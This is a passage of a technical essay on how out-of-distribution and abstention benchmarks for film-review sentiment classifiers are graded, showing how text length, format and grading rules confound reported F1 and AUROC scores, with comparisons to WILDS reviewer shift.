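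### The second classifier

The film-review classifier, which can be the point estimate, the ensemble or a set of sampled classifiers, first gives a text a probability of being positive. Six measures of uncertainty summarise that prediction. A neural network with 50 neurons takes only these six numbers as input and outputs a probability for "abstain". If this probability is above a threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise it returns the film-review classifier's label.

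The right decision depends on the source of the text and, for film reviews only, on the label:

| Text | First classifier's label | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Film review | Correct | Keep the label |
| Film review | Wrong | Abstain |
| Any foreign text | Correct, wrong or meaningless | Abstain |

The system gets the same credit for abstaining on a filler string as for labelling a film review correctly.

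The six measures are less informative for the point estimate than for the other methods. With two classes, any uncertainty measure computed from a single prediction depends only on the probability p, so the six together contain no more information than p.

For an ensemble, the measures also capture disagreement between its members, and the network can learn from either high or low disagreement. With the tighter prior, the members disagree less on foreign text than on film reviews, so a network trained on foreign text could learn to treat unusually low disagreement as a warning sign. A good score on this test therefore requires only that the uncertainty scores differ on unfamiliar text in some way the network can learn, not that uncertainty rises.

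### What the detector has already met

A detector has an easier task if it has trained on the kinds of text in its test. The appendix describes only one collection of foreign text, the five appliance sets, and doesn't reserve any kind of text for testing alone. If the detector trained on part of this collection, it could learn the typical uncertainty scores of raw records and filler. A stricter test would train it on four of the sets and test it on the fifth, once for each set, to show how well it works on an unanticipated kind of text.

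The threshold also depends on foreign text. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 on held-out data, and they note that this requires a representative validation set. So even if a detector's network had never trained on filler, its threshold would suit a mixture that includes filler. For film reviews, Liang and colleagues report results only at this best threshold, not at the default of 0.5.

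The results on handwritten digits suggest that the detector's training data had a far smaller share of foreign images than its test data. The test used 2,000 familiar and 2,000 foreign images, and about 54% of cases called for abstaining. With a threshold of 0.5, the point estimate's detector had a precision of 0.846 and a recall of 0.162, so it flagged only about 10% of the images. A detector trained on the test mixture should give an average probability of about 0.54. To produce that average with only a tenth of the images above 0.5, nearly all the others would have to be just below it, which seems less likely.

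### Correct answers graded as errors

The grading rule makes sense for metadata text and filler, which have no correct label. It is harder to justify for appliance reviews, which the classifier may well label correctly.

If the classifier is right on 85% of the 5,000 appliance reviews, the rule counts 4,250 correct labels as errors. It might also count correct labels as errors for thousands of raw review records, since each record contains a complete review. If the classifier were also right on 85% of 5,000 such records, the total would be 8,500.

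The rule also doesn't measure improvement in the first classifier. Raising its accuracy on appliance reviews from 60% to 95% would add 1,750 correct labels, but abstaining would still be the right decision on all 5,000 reviews under the rule. If the better classifier were also more confident on these reviews, its detector would probably score worse.

### Why always abstaining scores 0.72

The test has 25,000 film reviews and 25,000 foreign texts. With a prior variance of 1, the ensemble labels 87.75% of the film reviews correctly and gets about 3,060 wrong. The positives, the cases that call for abstaining, are these errors plus all the foreign texts. They number about 28,060, or 56% of the total.

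The results for HMC with the tighter prior confirm these proportions. Its detector correctly abstained on 49.6% of all cases and missed another 7.0%, so 56.6% were positives. HMC's accuracy of 86.7% implies about 3,325 errors on film reviews. Adding the 25,000 unfamiliar inputs, which all count as wrong, gives 28,325 out of 50,000, which is also 56.6%.

A system that always abstains has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives, φ, which gives

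F1 = 2φ / (1 + φ).

For φ = 0.561, F1 is 0.72, so the baseline for any detector on this test is 0.72 rather than zero. The next table compares the ensemble's result with those of four imaginary detectors. The fourth is based on the assumption that the classifier labels 85% of appliance reviews correctly and that the other four foreign sets have no correct labels.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
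|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on everything | 0.56 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Abstains on all foreign text and on no film reviews | 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Abstains on all film errors and on nothing else | 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Abstains on everything except correct labels | 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble, prior variance 1 | 0.968 | 0.880 | 0.922 |

The second detector can't identify any misclassified film reviews, yet it has a higher F1 than the ensemble. The fourth does what a user who wants correct labels needs, but its F1 is 0.918 before rounding, slightly below the ensemble's, because the 4,250 correct labels it keeps on appliance reviews count as errors under the rule.

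We also can't tell from the ensemble's recall of 0.880 how many film errors it catches. It misses about 3,370 positives, which is more than the number of film errors. Those misses could include every film error and about 300 foreign texts, or they could all be foreign texts.

The detector's precision of 0.968 narrows this range, because it implies about 820 false alarms, all on correctly labelled film reviews. A two-class classifier always chooses the label to which it gives the higher probability, so if it is calibrated, at most about half the labels in a group with similar confidence should be wrong. The ensemble seems slightly underconfident on film reviews, which makes a group with mostly wrong labels even less likely. The detector therefore probably catches no more film errors than it raises false alarms, or at most 27% of all film errors.

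AUROC gives a little more information. Since the positives are 89% foreign text and 11% film errors, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = 0.891 × A_foreign + 0.109 × A_errors.

Here A_foreign is the AUROC for telling foreign text from correctly labelled film reviews, and A_errors is the AUROC for telling film errors from those reviews. The ensemble's overall AUROC is 0.959. Even if A_foreign were 1, A_errors would have to be at least 0.62, so the detector's scores rank film errors better than chance. For the combined SMC runs, which have an overall AUROC of 0.944, the same calculation doesn't rule out that film errors are ranked no better than chance.

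### A different share of foreign text

Xia (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out of Distribution Data*, describes a deployed classifier's inputs as a mixture. A share α comes from the training distribution and the rest from elsewhere. In the abstention test α is 0.5. If the ensemble's accuracy on film reviews stays at 87.75%, the share of positives under the same grading rule is 1 − 0.8775α:

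| Share of film reviews (α) | Share of positives | F1 for always abstaining | Film errors as a share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 56% | 0.72 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 21% | 0.35 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 0.23 | 92% |

When foreign text is rare, almost all the positives are film errors, which have little influence on the published scores. Suppose α rises to 0.99 while the ensemble's detector keeps its threshold and its rates of catching each kind of text. Its F1 would fall from 0.92 to 0.11 if it catches no film errors, or to 0.41 if it catches 27% of them. A new threshold might do better, but choosing one would require knowing how well the detector finds film errors. Liang and colleagues could show this by reporting recall separately for film errors and each of the five foreign sets.

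### How the methods rank

The ranking of the methods changes with the prior variance. These are the results at the threshold with the best F1:

| Method | Sets of weights | F1, variance 0.025 | AUROC, variance 0.025 | F1, variance 1 | AUROC, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 10 | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.959 |
| HMC | 10 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| SMC | 10 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.829 | 0.889 |
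| SMC, eight runs combined | 80 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.944 |

The F1 values agree with the reported precision and recall to within 0.004. With a prior variance of 1, the point estimate has an F1 of 0.807, only 0.09 above the score for always abstaining. The ensemble's F1 is 0.922, so disagreement between classifiers appears to help.

The eight SMC runs have a higher AUROC than the ensemble with the tighter prior (0.935 against 0.896), but a lower one with a prior variance of 1 (0.944 against 0.959). The prior variance may not be the only cause, because the samplers' settings also changed between the two experiments, including s, which rose from 0.1 to 0.35. But one would expect a change in this direction from the epistemic entropies, since the tighter prior left the ensemble's members with almost no disagreement.

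The ensemble's lead is also better supported than its deficit. With a prior variance of 1, it leads by 0.015 AUROC, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.004. With the tighter prior, it trails by 0.039, but its AUROC has a standard error of 0.025 over five runs, so the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors.

The combined SMC runs also have eight times as many sets of weights as the ensemble. Liang and colleagues compare methods by wall-clock time, and eight runs on separate processors take about as long as one. But an ensemble can also use extra processors, and the abstention results don't include an ensemble of 80. At equal size, the ensemble beats SMC with both priors. It beats HMC with the wider prior (variance 1) and practically ties with HMC with the tighter one. With the wider prior, combining eight HMC runs raises HMC's F1 to 0.920, about the same as the ensemble of ten.

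Liang and colleagues advise first choosing the prior variance to suit the point estimate and the ensemble, then choosing s for the samplers. For film reviews, this means using the wider prior, which is more accurate with every method, so the ensemble's win is the more relevant of the two results. Liang and colleagues say in their abstract that the confidence-estimation task demonstrates that their samplers give substantially better uncertainty. The film-review experiment with the wider prior does not support this claim, but the digit experiment does, since HMC with ten sets of weights had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.855 for the ensemble.

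### Keeping the true labels

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, takes a different approach to unfamiliar text. He replaces the softmax with a function that also takes into account how a text compares with the training data. It uses three quantities:

- Similarity, q, comes from sorting the training texts by their distance from the new one. Starting with the nearest, it counts how many in a row have the same predicted label as the new text and were labelled correctly. The count stops at the first text that fails either condition.
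- Distance, d, compares the new text's distance from its nearest training text with the same distance for held-out texts. It is close to 1 if the new text is unusually near and 0 if it is farther away than any of the held-out texts. The calculation is done for each class separately, and the lower value counts.
- Magnitude is the ordinary score for each class, written z.

The probability of class i is (2 + q) raised to the power d × zᵢ, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. With two classes, this becomes

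P(positive) = σ(d × log(2 + q) × g),

where g is the gap between the positive and negative scores. An ordinary softmax gives a gap of 1.5 a probability of 0.82. The new function gives that same gap very different probabilities:

| Similarity (q) | Distance value (d) | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 98 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Any | 0 | 0.50 |

A text far enough from every training text therefore gets an even split, however large its gap. Liang and colleagues' film-review classifier lacks this safeguard because it responds to only one direction in the embedding space.

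The safeguard works only if unfamiliar text appears far from the training reviews. Schmaltz measures distance in a compressed representation. A small network added to the language model learns this representation from the labelled training texts, while the language model stays fixed. That network might discard the features that distinguish filler from film reviews, since they don't help it predict sentiment. Filler could then appear close to film reviews.

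*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* tests the method on sentiment. It uses 18,000 IMDb reviews for training and setting thresholds, and another 1,583 for testing. The shifted test set is the 4,750 social media posts mentioned earlier, from the 2017 SemEval competition. They differ from film reviews in topic, style and length, but each post keeps its true label. The method needs no text from outside film reviews for training or setting its thresholds, so the posts are new to it.

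The test grades only the predictions that a method keeps, those with a probability of at least 0.95. At least 95% of these must be correct within each predicted label and within each true label. A method that rejects everything meets this standard without being useful, so methods that pass rank higher the fewer texts they reject. Always abstaining therefore ranks last among them, although it gets an F1 of 0.72 on the appliance test.

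Splitting the results by true label matters when most reviews are positive. For example, a method might keep 850 appliance reviews, 800 positive and 50 negative, and make 20 mistakes, all on negative reviews. Its overall accuracy would be 97.6%, but it would be right on only 30 of the 50 negative reviews, or 60%, so it would fail the test.

The method also has a stricter rule for keeping predictions, which combines similarity, distance and magnitude into one adjusted similarity value. It raises the minimum for this value step by step until the probability thresholds for both classes, calculated from held-out reviews, are at least 0.95. If no minimum achieves this, the method abstains on everything, which the paper treats as a sign that the model is too weak or the data are insufficient. The paper reports that the resulting system is more robust to shifted and foreign text than existing ways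 of calibrating a softmax, while keeping predictions on a useful share of familiar text.

This grading method has its own gaps. Removing the neutral posts removes cases where abstaining would be right, and a real stream of posts would contain many of them. The method also can't grade filler or metadata text, because text without a correct label can't count toward an accuracy figure.

The shuffled film reviews and posts are a partial substitute. A review with its words in random order often still contains enough evidence to identify its label, since a word-count classifier does well on IMDb without using word order. Treating every shuffled review as an error would therefore have the same problem as treating every appliance review as one.

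### Which grading fits which user

The two ways of grading can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose the first classifier labels 900 of 1,000 appliance reviews correctly. System A abstains on all 1,000. System B keeps 850 labels, 830 of them correct, and abstains on the other 150. Under the rule of Liang and colleagues, A makes 1,000 right decisions and B makes 150. If the systems are graded on the true labels, A returns nothing useful, while B returns 830 correct labels and 20 wrong ones.

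In some settings, a user may have good reasons to prefer A. Before anyone has checked labels from a new source, the user doesn't know that 900 of them are correct, and even the correct ones may depend on features that the next product category won't share. Counting every answer on unfamiliar text as wrong also lets testers use any source without paying for labels. A company that has approved its classifier only for film reviews may want to be alerted to every dishwasher review, including those labelled correctly.

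The choice can also depend on how bad it is to have a person check a review, compared with a wrong label. If a check is c times as bad, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error is above c. With c = 0.10 and an accuracy of 85% on appliance reviews, abstaining on all of them is better than keeping all of them, because the average chance of error is 0.15. At 95% accuracy, keeping them all is better. A system that can tell risky reviews from safe ones can do better than either policy, but it gets credit for this only if it is graded with true labels.

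The appliance test set could serve both kinds of user if its results were reported separately. For appliance reviews, the star ratings can be used to measure the accuracy of the labels that the system keeps and the share of correct labels that it rejects. For metadata text, raw metadata records and filler, the useful figure is the share that the system labels when it should abstain. Raw review records could go in either group, depending on whether the user wants a label for a review inside a database record or a warning that the input has the wrong format.

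## Length, format and style as giveaways

Other kinds of text can differ from film reviews in length and format as well as in subject and opinion. For example, a filler string has at most ten words, and a JSON record opens with a brace. If a classifier is less certain about such texts, the cause might be their length or format. Telling these causes apart requires comparisons that change only one at a time, but most published test sets change several at once.

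### The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel

The film-review classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel averages word vectors of 50 numbers each, which started out random and changed during training on IMDb. Besides error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether low confidence identified reviews from two other sources, one with customers' reviews of products and one with snippets by professional film critics. These are the results in percent, with foreign texts as the positives:

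| Foreign set | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Share of foreign texts | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 95 | 60 | 11 | 62 |
| Film snippets | 94 | 80 | 28 | 63 |
| Both | 94 | 84 | 34 | 63 |

The classifier's mean confidence was 74% on the IMDb reviews it got wrong, and lower on both out-of-distribution sets. The film snippets were almost as easy to flag as the product reviews, so AUROC can be high even when the subject stays the same.

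Both foreign sets consist of short texts. The film snippets average 20 words and the product reviews 19 (Kim, 2014, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*), while IMDb reviews average 231 (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023, *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*). A detector that flagged every text under 50 words would probably have done well on both sets.

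It is less clear that length caused the low confidence. Averages over few words vary more, which should, if anything, make confidence higher on short texts. But many programs add blanks to short texts to make all texts the same length. If this program included the blanks in its average, short texts would get low confidence. Suppose the words of a 200-word review and a 20-word snippet both average a score of 3, and the program pads both texts to 400 positions with blanks that score zero. The review then has a gap of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while the snippet has a gap of 0.15 and a probability of 0.54. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't mention padding in their description of the classifier.

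Unfamiliar words are another possible cause. The word vectors started out random, so if a word is rare in IMDb reviews, its vector would carry little information about sentiment. Low confidence could also be justified, because a single sentence may not reveal the critic's verdict. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a similar classifier was only 68.5% accurate on SST-2, a relabelled version of the film snippets. The mean confidence of 63% is close to that accuracy.

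The baseline therefore shows that low confidence can separate IMDb reviews from short reviews by other people, but not that the classifier responds to a change of subject. Testing that would require product reviews as long as the IMDb reviews, which neither foreign set contains.

### How many foreign texts there were

Hendrycks and Gimpel write that they used the 500 product reviews and 1,000 film snippets in the two test sets. Combined with 25,000 IMDb reviews, these would make up 2.0% and 3.8% of the texts, but the reported shares are 11% and 28%. Those shares would require about 3,090 product reviews and 9,720 snippets, or about 2,720 and 8,570 if they counted only the IMDb reviews that the classifier labelled correctly.

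A smaller IMDb set can't explain the mismatch, because the two shares would require sets of different sizes. For 500 product reviews to make up 11% of the total, there would have to be about 4,050 IMDb reviews; for 1,000 snippets to make up 28%, there would have to be about 2,570. The first version of the paper, from October 2016, has the same sentence and shares, so the mismatch didn't arise in revision.

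Kim lists 3,775 product reviews and 10,662 snippets in the full datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel may have mistakenly used everything except the test reviews. That would leave 9,662 snippets and a share of 27.9%, which fits, but 3,275 product reviews and a share of 11.6%, which rounds to 12 instead of 11. Their code is public and should show which files they loaded.

The mistake has little effect on AUROC but a larger effect on precision. By a standard approximation, the standard error of the difference between the two AUROCs is about 0.9 percentage points with the smaller sets and 0.3 with the larger ones, so the two AUROCs are close in either case. A threshold that flags 75% of the product reviews and 5% of the IMDb reviews would have a precision of 65% with 3,090 product reviews and 23% with 500.

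### Lengths and formats in the appliance test set

Liang and colleagues don't report the lengths of their texts, but one can estimate some of them from totals for the whole Appliances category. McAuley Lab counts 92.8 million tokens in 2.1 million reviews, about 44 per review, and 95.3 million tokens of metadata for 94,300 products, about 1,010 per product.

A raw review record is longer than the review it contains. In McAuley Lab's sample record, the review has 61 words and the whole record has 86, counting each piece of text between spaces as a word. The extra 25 are ten field names, a seven-word headline and eight other values. Adding 25 words to the average appliance review would bring it to about 70.

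| Text | Rough average length | Visible format |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 231 words | Full paragraphs, often with HTML line-break tags |
| Appliance reviews | 44 tokens | A few sentences |
| Metadata text | Unknown, but shorter than the full metadata | A title followed by a list of features |
| Raw review records | 70 words | Braces, quotation marks, field names and codes |
| Raw metadata records | 1,000 tokens | The same, with a long description in some records |
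| Filler strings | 5 or 6 words | Latin words without sentences |

The average appliance review is about a fifth as long as the average film review, and the average metadata record is more than four times as long. Tokens and words aren't quite the same, and the texts that Liang and colleagues drew may not be typical of the category, but the differences are too large for these problems to explain.

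Length alone can't explain the uncertainty that Liang and colleagues measured. With a prior variance of 1, the point estimate had a mean entropy of 0.407 nats on appliance reviews and 0.570 on raw review records, even though the records are closer in length to film reviews. The records' field names and codes are a more likely cause of the difference. Filler strings, by far the shortest texts, had slightly lower entropy than the records.

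### A detector that only measures length

A simple rule that flags short texts would catch appliance reviews and filler but miss metadata records, which are longer than film reviews. A better rule measures how unusual a text's length is in either direction. If n is the number of words in the text, the score is

|log n − μ| / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log n in the film reviews used for training. This detector needs no foreign text and takes no account of what the words are.

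If film reviews have a median length of 193 words and the log of their word count n is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.6, their average length is 231 words, as in IMDb. A text's score is the distance between its log n and the film-review mean of log n, divided by σ. A film review of 231 words scores 0.3, an appliance review of 44 words scores 2.5, a metadata record of 1,000 words scores 2.7 and a five-word filler string scores 6.1.

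If log n also has a normal distribution for appliance reviews, with a mean length of 44 words and a standard deviation of 1, the length detector would have an AUROC of about 0.93 on them. On filler it would be practically 1. A second rule that flags any text with an opening brace would catch all the raw records if they kept their JSON format. The mean AUROC over the five sets would then be 0.89 even if the detector did no better than chance on metadata text, and 0.97 if it reached 0.90 there. Given the ensemble's overall score in the abstention test with a prior variance of 1, its AUROC for telling foreign text from correctly labelled film reviews must be at least 0.954. Two simple rules might therefore match the ensemble's ten trained classifiers at spotting foreign text.

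One published result shows how strong the length cue can be. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues tried to identify foreign text by its low probability under a language model. A text's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so it falls as the text gets longer. If each word contributes −4, a 231-word review totals −924 and a 20-word snippet totals −80. The detector therefore ranked long IMDb reviews as more foreign than the short SST-2 sentences it was meant to flag. Its AUROC was close to 0, so reversing the scores would have made it almost perfect.

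Results for every shifted test set should include the AUROC of a detector that uses only text length. If the classifier's uncertainty scores lower than this detector, a user who only wants to flag text from the shifted sources would do better by counting words. If it scores higher, the classifier must be responding to something besides length. The comparison doesn't show whether the classifier also responds to length, since two detectors can get the same score for different reasons.

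### Background shift and semantic shift

Length, format and subject are mostly what Arora and colleagues call background features, which have no association with the label. Write b for these and s for the semantic features, which do. If the two groups are independent and P(b|y) = P(b), then

P(y|x) ∝ P(s|y) × P(b|y) × P(y) ∝ P(s|y) × P(y)

P(x) = P(s) × P(b).

Background features do not affect an ideal classifier's confidence, but they do affect the probability of the text, P(x). A detector based on confidence should therefore miss background shift but respond to semantic shift, in which features associated with the label change. A density detector, which flags texts with a low P(x), should respond to either kind of shift.

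Appliance reviews mainly involve background shift, so an ideal classifier could be confident on them. Filler and metadata text, however, have no features that favour either label, so P(y|x) equals P(y), which is 0.5 for balanced training data, and the entropy should be at its maximum. Liang and colleagues found average entropies that were in the expected order but below that maximum.

To test the theory on real text, Arora and colleagues compared RoBERTa's confidence with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model they had also trained on the familiar texts. Perplexity is exp(−A), where A is the average log probability per word. It is high when the model assigns the words low probability, and averaging removes the direct effect of length.

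For semantic shift, they trained on some topics and tested on others. Confidence had an AUROC of 78.9 on news stories and 88.8 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 60.2 and 75.4 for perplexity. For background shift, they used pairs of sentiment datasets. Baran and colleagues later tested eight detectors on the same pairs, including confidence and a nearest-neighbour detector that measures how far a text's embedding is from those of the training texts. In both studies, the classifier was the base version of RoBERTa:

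| Trained on | Foreign set | Confidence (Arora) | Perplexity (Arora) | Confidence (Baran) | Nearest neighbours (Baran) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | SST-2 | 82.6 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 97.8 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 67.1 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 97.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 66.2 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5 | 98.7 | 75.7 | 87.8 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 61.8 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9 | 98.9 | 91.6 | 98.5 |

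Confidence is the weaker detector in every row of both studies, as the theory predicts. But an AUROC of 85 is well above chance, so the theory's strict separation doesn't hold for real classifiers. Short film reviews may contain weaker evidence of sentiment than long ones. If so, a change in length is also a semantic shift.

Subject matters less than one might expect. When IMDb reviews were the familiar texts, both perplexity and confidence distinguished them more easily from SST-2's film reviews than from Yelp's business reviews. Yelp reviews average 133 words, which is much closer to IMDb's average of 231 than to the 10 words that Baran and colleagues give for SST-2. Even perplexity may partly reflect length, because a language model has little context for the first few words of a text, and these make up a larger share of a short text.

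A detector with an AUROC of 67.1 can also be less useful than it sounds. If the confidence detector were set to catch 95% of Yelp reviews, it would also falsely flag 82.6% of IMDb reviews. With perplexity, the false alarm rate would be 70.2%.

The two studies' results for confidence differ by 3 to 18 percentage points on the same pairs. Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa for three passes through the data, while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 and stopped when the results no longer improved. The texts may differ too. Kim reports an average of 19 words for SST-2 sentences, about twice Baran and colleagues' figure, probably because the SST-2 training data also include phrases cut from sentences. A dataset's name alone therefore doesn't tell a reader how long the test texts were.

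### Detectors that use the embedding

Baran and colleagues chose methods that work on an already trained classifier and need no out-of-distribution text for training. Some use only the classifier's output. The energy score, for example, depends on how high both raw scores are, not just the gap between them. It did slightly worse than confidence on both IMDb comparisons, with AUROCs of 84.3 on SST-2 and 74.9 on Yelp.

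The two best methods, nearest neighbours and virtual-logit matching (ViM), also use the embedding. ViM, which combines the embedding with the classifier's scores, reached 97.3 on SST-2 and 98.4 on Yelp. This fits the earlier geometry, in which a linear classifier responds to only one direction of the embedding, while a distance can use all of them. All-mpnet-base-v2 already provides an embedding of every text, so a nearest-neighbour detector would be easy to add to the appliance test.

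Such a detector might score well by picking up length and format. That is fine for a user who wants to flag anything that isn't an ordinary film review, but a high score wouldn't show that the detector recognises unfamiliar subjects.

Length can also make a detector worse. Baran and colleagues trained a topic classifier on news headlines, which average 10 words. The detector ViM was better at flagging the short SST-2 texts (96.0) than the long IMDb reviews (90.6), although both are about films. Baran and colleagues warn that ViM is probably unreliable when the training texts are short and the foreign texts are long.

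Density detectors have a different weakness, which is repetitive text. Arora and colleagues tested a language model as a detector on sentence pairs to which other researchers had added "and true is true" five times. Because repeated words are easy to predict, the detector rated these texts as more normal than unaltered ones. Its AUROC was 19.6, far below the 50 expected from guessing.

### What happens when the cues match

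In the headline experiment, SST-2 texts are about as long as the headlines, while IMDb reviews are 23 times as long. The classifier's confidence distinguished IMDb reviews from headlines with an AUROC of 96.6, but SST-2 texts with only 84.2. The AUROC for nearest neighbours fell less, from 99.8 on IMDb to 96.4 on SST-2. Not all of this difference is a flaw in the test, because a longer review contains more evidence that it isn't a headline.

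Baran and colleagues also made nonsense that was harder to spot than lorem ipsum. They pooled the words of all the headlines on each topic and redistributed them at random, keeping the number of words in each headline. The resulting texts had familiar vocabulary and the right length but no meaning. Confidence had an AUROC of 59.0 on them, and nearest neighbours had 67.6, the best result of the eight methods. The same two detectors scored 95.1 and 99.6 on texts in nine foreign languages. If sentiment classifiers behave similarly, their uncertainty on lorem ipsum comes mostly from its unfamiliar words or its length and is little evidence of whether they can recognise nonsense.

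Lightly edited film reviews contain even fewer cues. Other researchers had asked people to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews while changing as little as possible. When Arora and colleagues used these as foreign text, confidence had an AUROC of 63.7 and perplexity 53.5. A classifier trained to tell the edited reviews from the originals by their words alone reached only 77.5, compared with 100 for telling Yelp reviews from IMDb reviews. Many users wouldn't want to flag the edited reviews, since they are still film reviews with clear opinions. But the result shows that the detectors perform much worse when subject, style and length stay nearly the same.

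### Controls for the appliance test

Four comparisons would separate most of the causes in the appliance test:

| Cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Length | Full film reviews and short passages from the same reviews |
| Subject and source | Short film passages and appliance reviews of the same length |
| JSON format | Film reviews as plain text and the same reviews inside JSON records |
| Unfamiliar words in filler | Lorem ipsum and equally long strings of random words from film reviews |

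The first two comparisons would show how much of the increase in uncertainty on appliance reviews is due to length. With a prior variance of 1, the point estimate's mean entropy is 0.306 nats on film reviews and 0.407 on appliance reviews. If it were 0.390 on film passages with the same lengths as the appliance reviews, length would account for 0.084 of the 0.101 difference. Subject, source and star ratings together would account for the other 0.017.

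Shortening a review may remove the sentence that contains the verdict, so some of the extra uncertainty on passages would be justified. Taking passages from random positions would at least avoid always keeping the beginning. Another option is to select unusually long appliance reviews, though people who write 200 words about a dishwasher may have stronger opinions than most customers.

Cutting or padding all texts to the same number of tokens is easier but doesn't fully match their lengths. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* uses a fixed length of 64 tokens, which removes the advantage of longer texts, but a ten-word sentence with 50 padding tokens still contains only ten words.

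The simplest control for markup is to remove HTML tags from both film and appliance reviews before computing the embeddings. That doesn't work for the raw records, because the test is about their format. Putting film reviews into the same kind of record would show how much uncertainty the format adds when the opinion is about a film. These records should have the same field names, field order and quotation marks as the Amazon records, with ratings and codes generated at random so that they don't reveal the label.

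Liang and colleagues could then report the number of texts, their average length and two AUROCs for each set, one for the classifier's uncertainty and one for the length detector. The length detector would score perfectly on filler, so a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 would do no better than a word count. Appliance reviews and film passages of the same length would be a harder test, because the length detector would score about 0.5.

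## How the test compares with shift in deployment

A company that deploys a film-review classifier can't choose the text the classifier receives. New people write reviews, new products go on sale and the language changes. The company may also apply the classifier to another website, where a larger share of the reviews may be positive, and a software fault may send it text that isn't a review.

Appliance reviews differ from the IMDb training data in all of these ways except the last. The reviewers, products, platform and period are new, and the class balance probably is too. If the classifier is less certain about appliance reviews, we can't tell which change is responsible. The appliance test set also leaves out the mildest and probably most common shift, to new film reviews by people who aren't in the training data.

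Even appliance reviews may be closer to the training data than many of the texts a classifier handles in deployment. A site that collects star ratings has little need for a sentiment classifier. Classifiers are more useful for text without ratings, such as emails to customer service, which differ from both IMDb and Amazon reviews.

### Software faults

A simple mistake could send raw records or filler strings to a working classifier, even though both look artificial. Suppose a program takes the "text" field from each Amazon review record. If a programmer forgets to name the field and the software turns the whole record into a string, the classifier receives the raw record. The program doesn't crash, because the language model accepts any string and the classifier always returns a label.

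Metadata text could reach a deployed classifier in a similar way. Review records and product records both have a "title" field, which holds the review's headline in one and the product's name in the other, so a program that opens the wrong file would still find a field with the right name. Filler text could come from a web designer who tests a review form with lorem ipsum and forgets to delete the entries.

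The entropies Liang and colleagues report suggest that a company could notice a fault affecting every input by monitoring average confidence. With a prior variance of 1, the point estimate's mean entropy is 0.306 nats on film reviews, so its mean confidence must be at least 0.78. On raw review records the mean entropy is 0.570 nats, so the mean confidence can be at most 0.75. Average confidence would therefore fall when the records began to arrive.

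A check for an opening brace would catch the same fault sooner, without a classifier. The classifier's uncertainty would be more useful for faults that simple rules miss, such as reviews that are cut off partway or contain garbled characters. The appliance test set includes no such reviews and no empty strings.

### New reviewers

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, isolate the effect of new reviewers better than the appliance test does. For a dataset called Amazon-WILDS, they trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, to predict one to five stars from the text of a review. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the main test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people, 75 from each. (The main text gives 5,008 training reviewers, but the appendix's figure of 1,252 fits the reported average of 196 reviews each.)

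They calculated the accuracy for each reviewer separately and reported the value at the tenth percentile, which means that the classifier did worse on about a tenth of reviewers. These are the results in percent:

| Test reviewers | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 74.7 | 57.3 |
| New | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| New, if reviewers differed only by chance | 71.9 | 65.4 |

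The last row is necessary because 75 reviews give only a rough estimate of the classifier's accuracy on one reviewer. The standard error is about five percentage points, so some reviewers would have low scores even if the classifier did equally well on everyone. Chance doesn't explain the actual spread, from 12% to 100%.

The 18.1-point drop that Koh and colleagues report for this dataset is the difference between the average and the tenth percentile among new reviewers. Among reviewers in the training data, the same difference is 17.4 points. The average is 2.8 points lower for new reviewers than for those in the training data, and the tenth percentile is 3.5 points lower. Most of the 18.1 points therefore come from differences between people, which also exist among the reviewers the classifier was trained on.

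Some of these differences are in how people give stars. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a customer writes that the shoes are decent but their colour fades very quickly, and gives them five stars. Another customer might give three stars with the same words. This is a concept shift, since the same text has a different label, and no measure of how unfamiliar the text is could detect it.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) addresses this problem by giving the model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, along with the review itself, on the theory that a person's style is a clue to how they rate. This improved both average and tenth-percentile accuracy. The method needs a history for each reviewer, which isn't available for a person's first review.

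Koh and colleagues tried three training methods meant to handle shift and a fourth that gives more weight to rare star ratings. With these methods, accuracy at the tenth percentile was between 52.0% and 53.3%, slightly below the 53.8% from ordinary training.

Chance explains more of the spread in accuracy between reviewers on Yelp than on Amazon. On Yelp, average accuracy on new reviewers was 71.5% and the tenth percentile was 56.0%. With only 25 test reviews per person, chance alone would have put the tenth percentile at 60.1%, 4.1 points above the actual figure. On Amazon the difference is 11.6 points.

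### Later years and new products

Koh and colleagues also tested other kinds of shift on Amazon and Yelp reviews. They compared each classifier with one trained on reviews from the new period or product category, so that the difficulty of the test reviews would affect both classifiers.

| Test reviews | Training reviews | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
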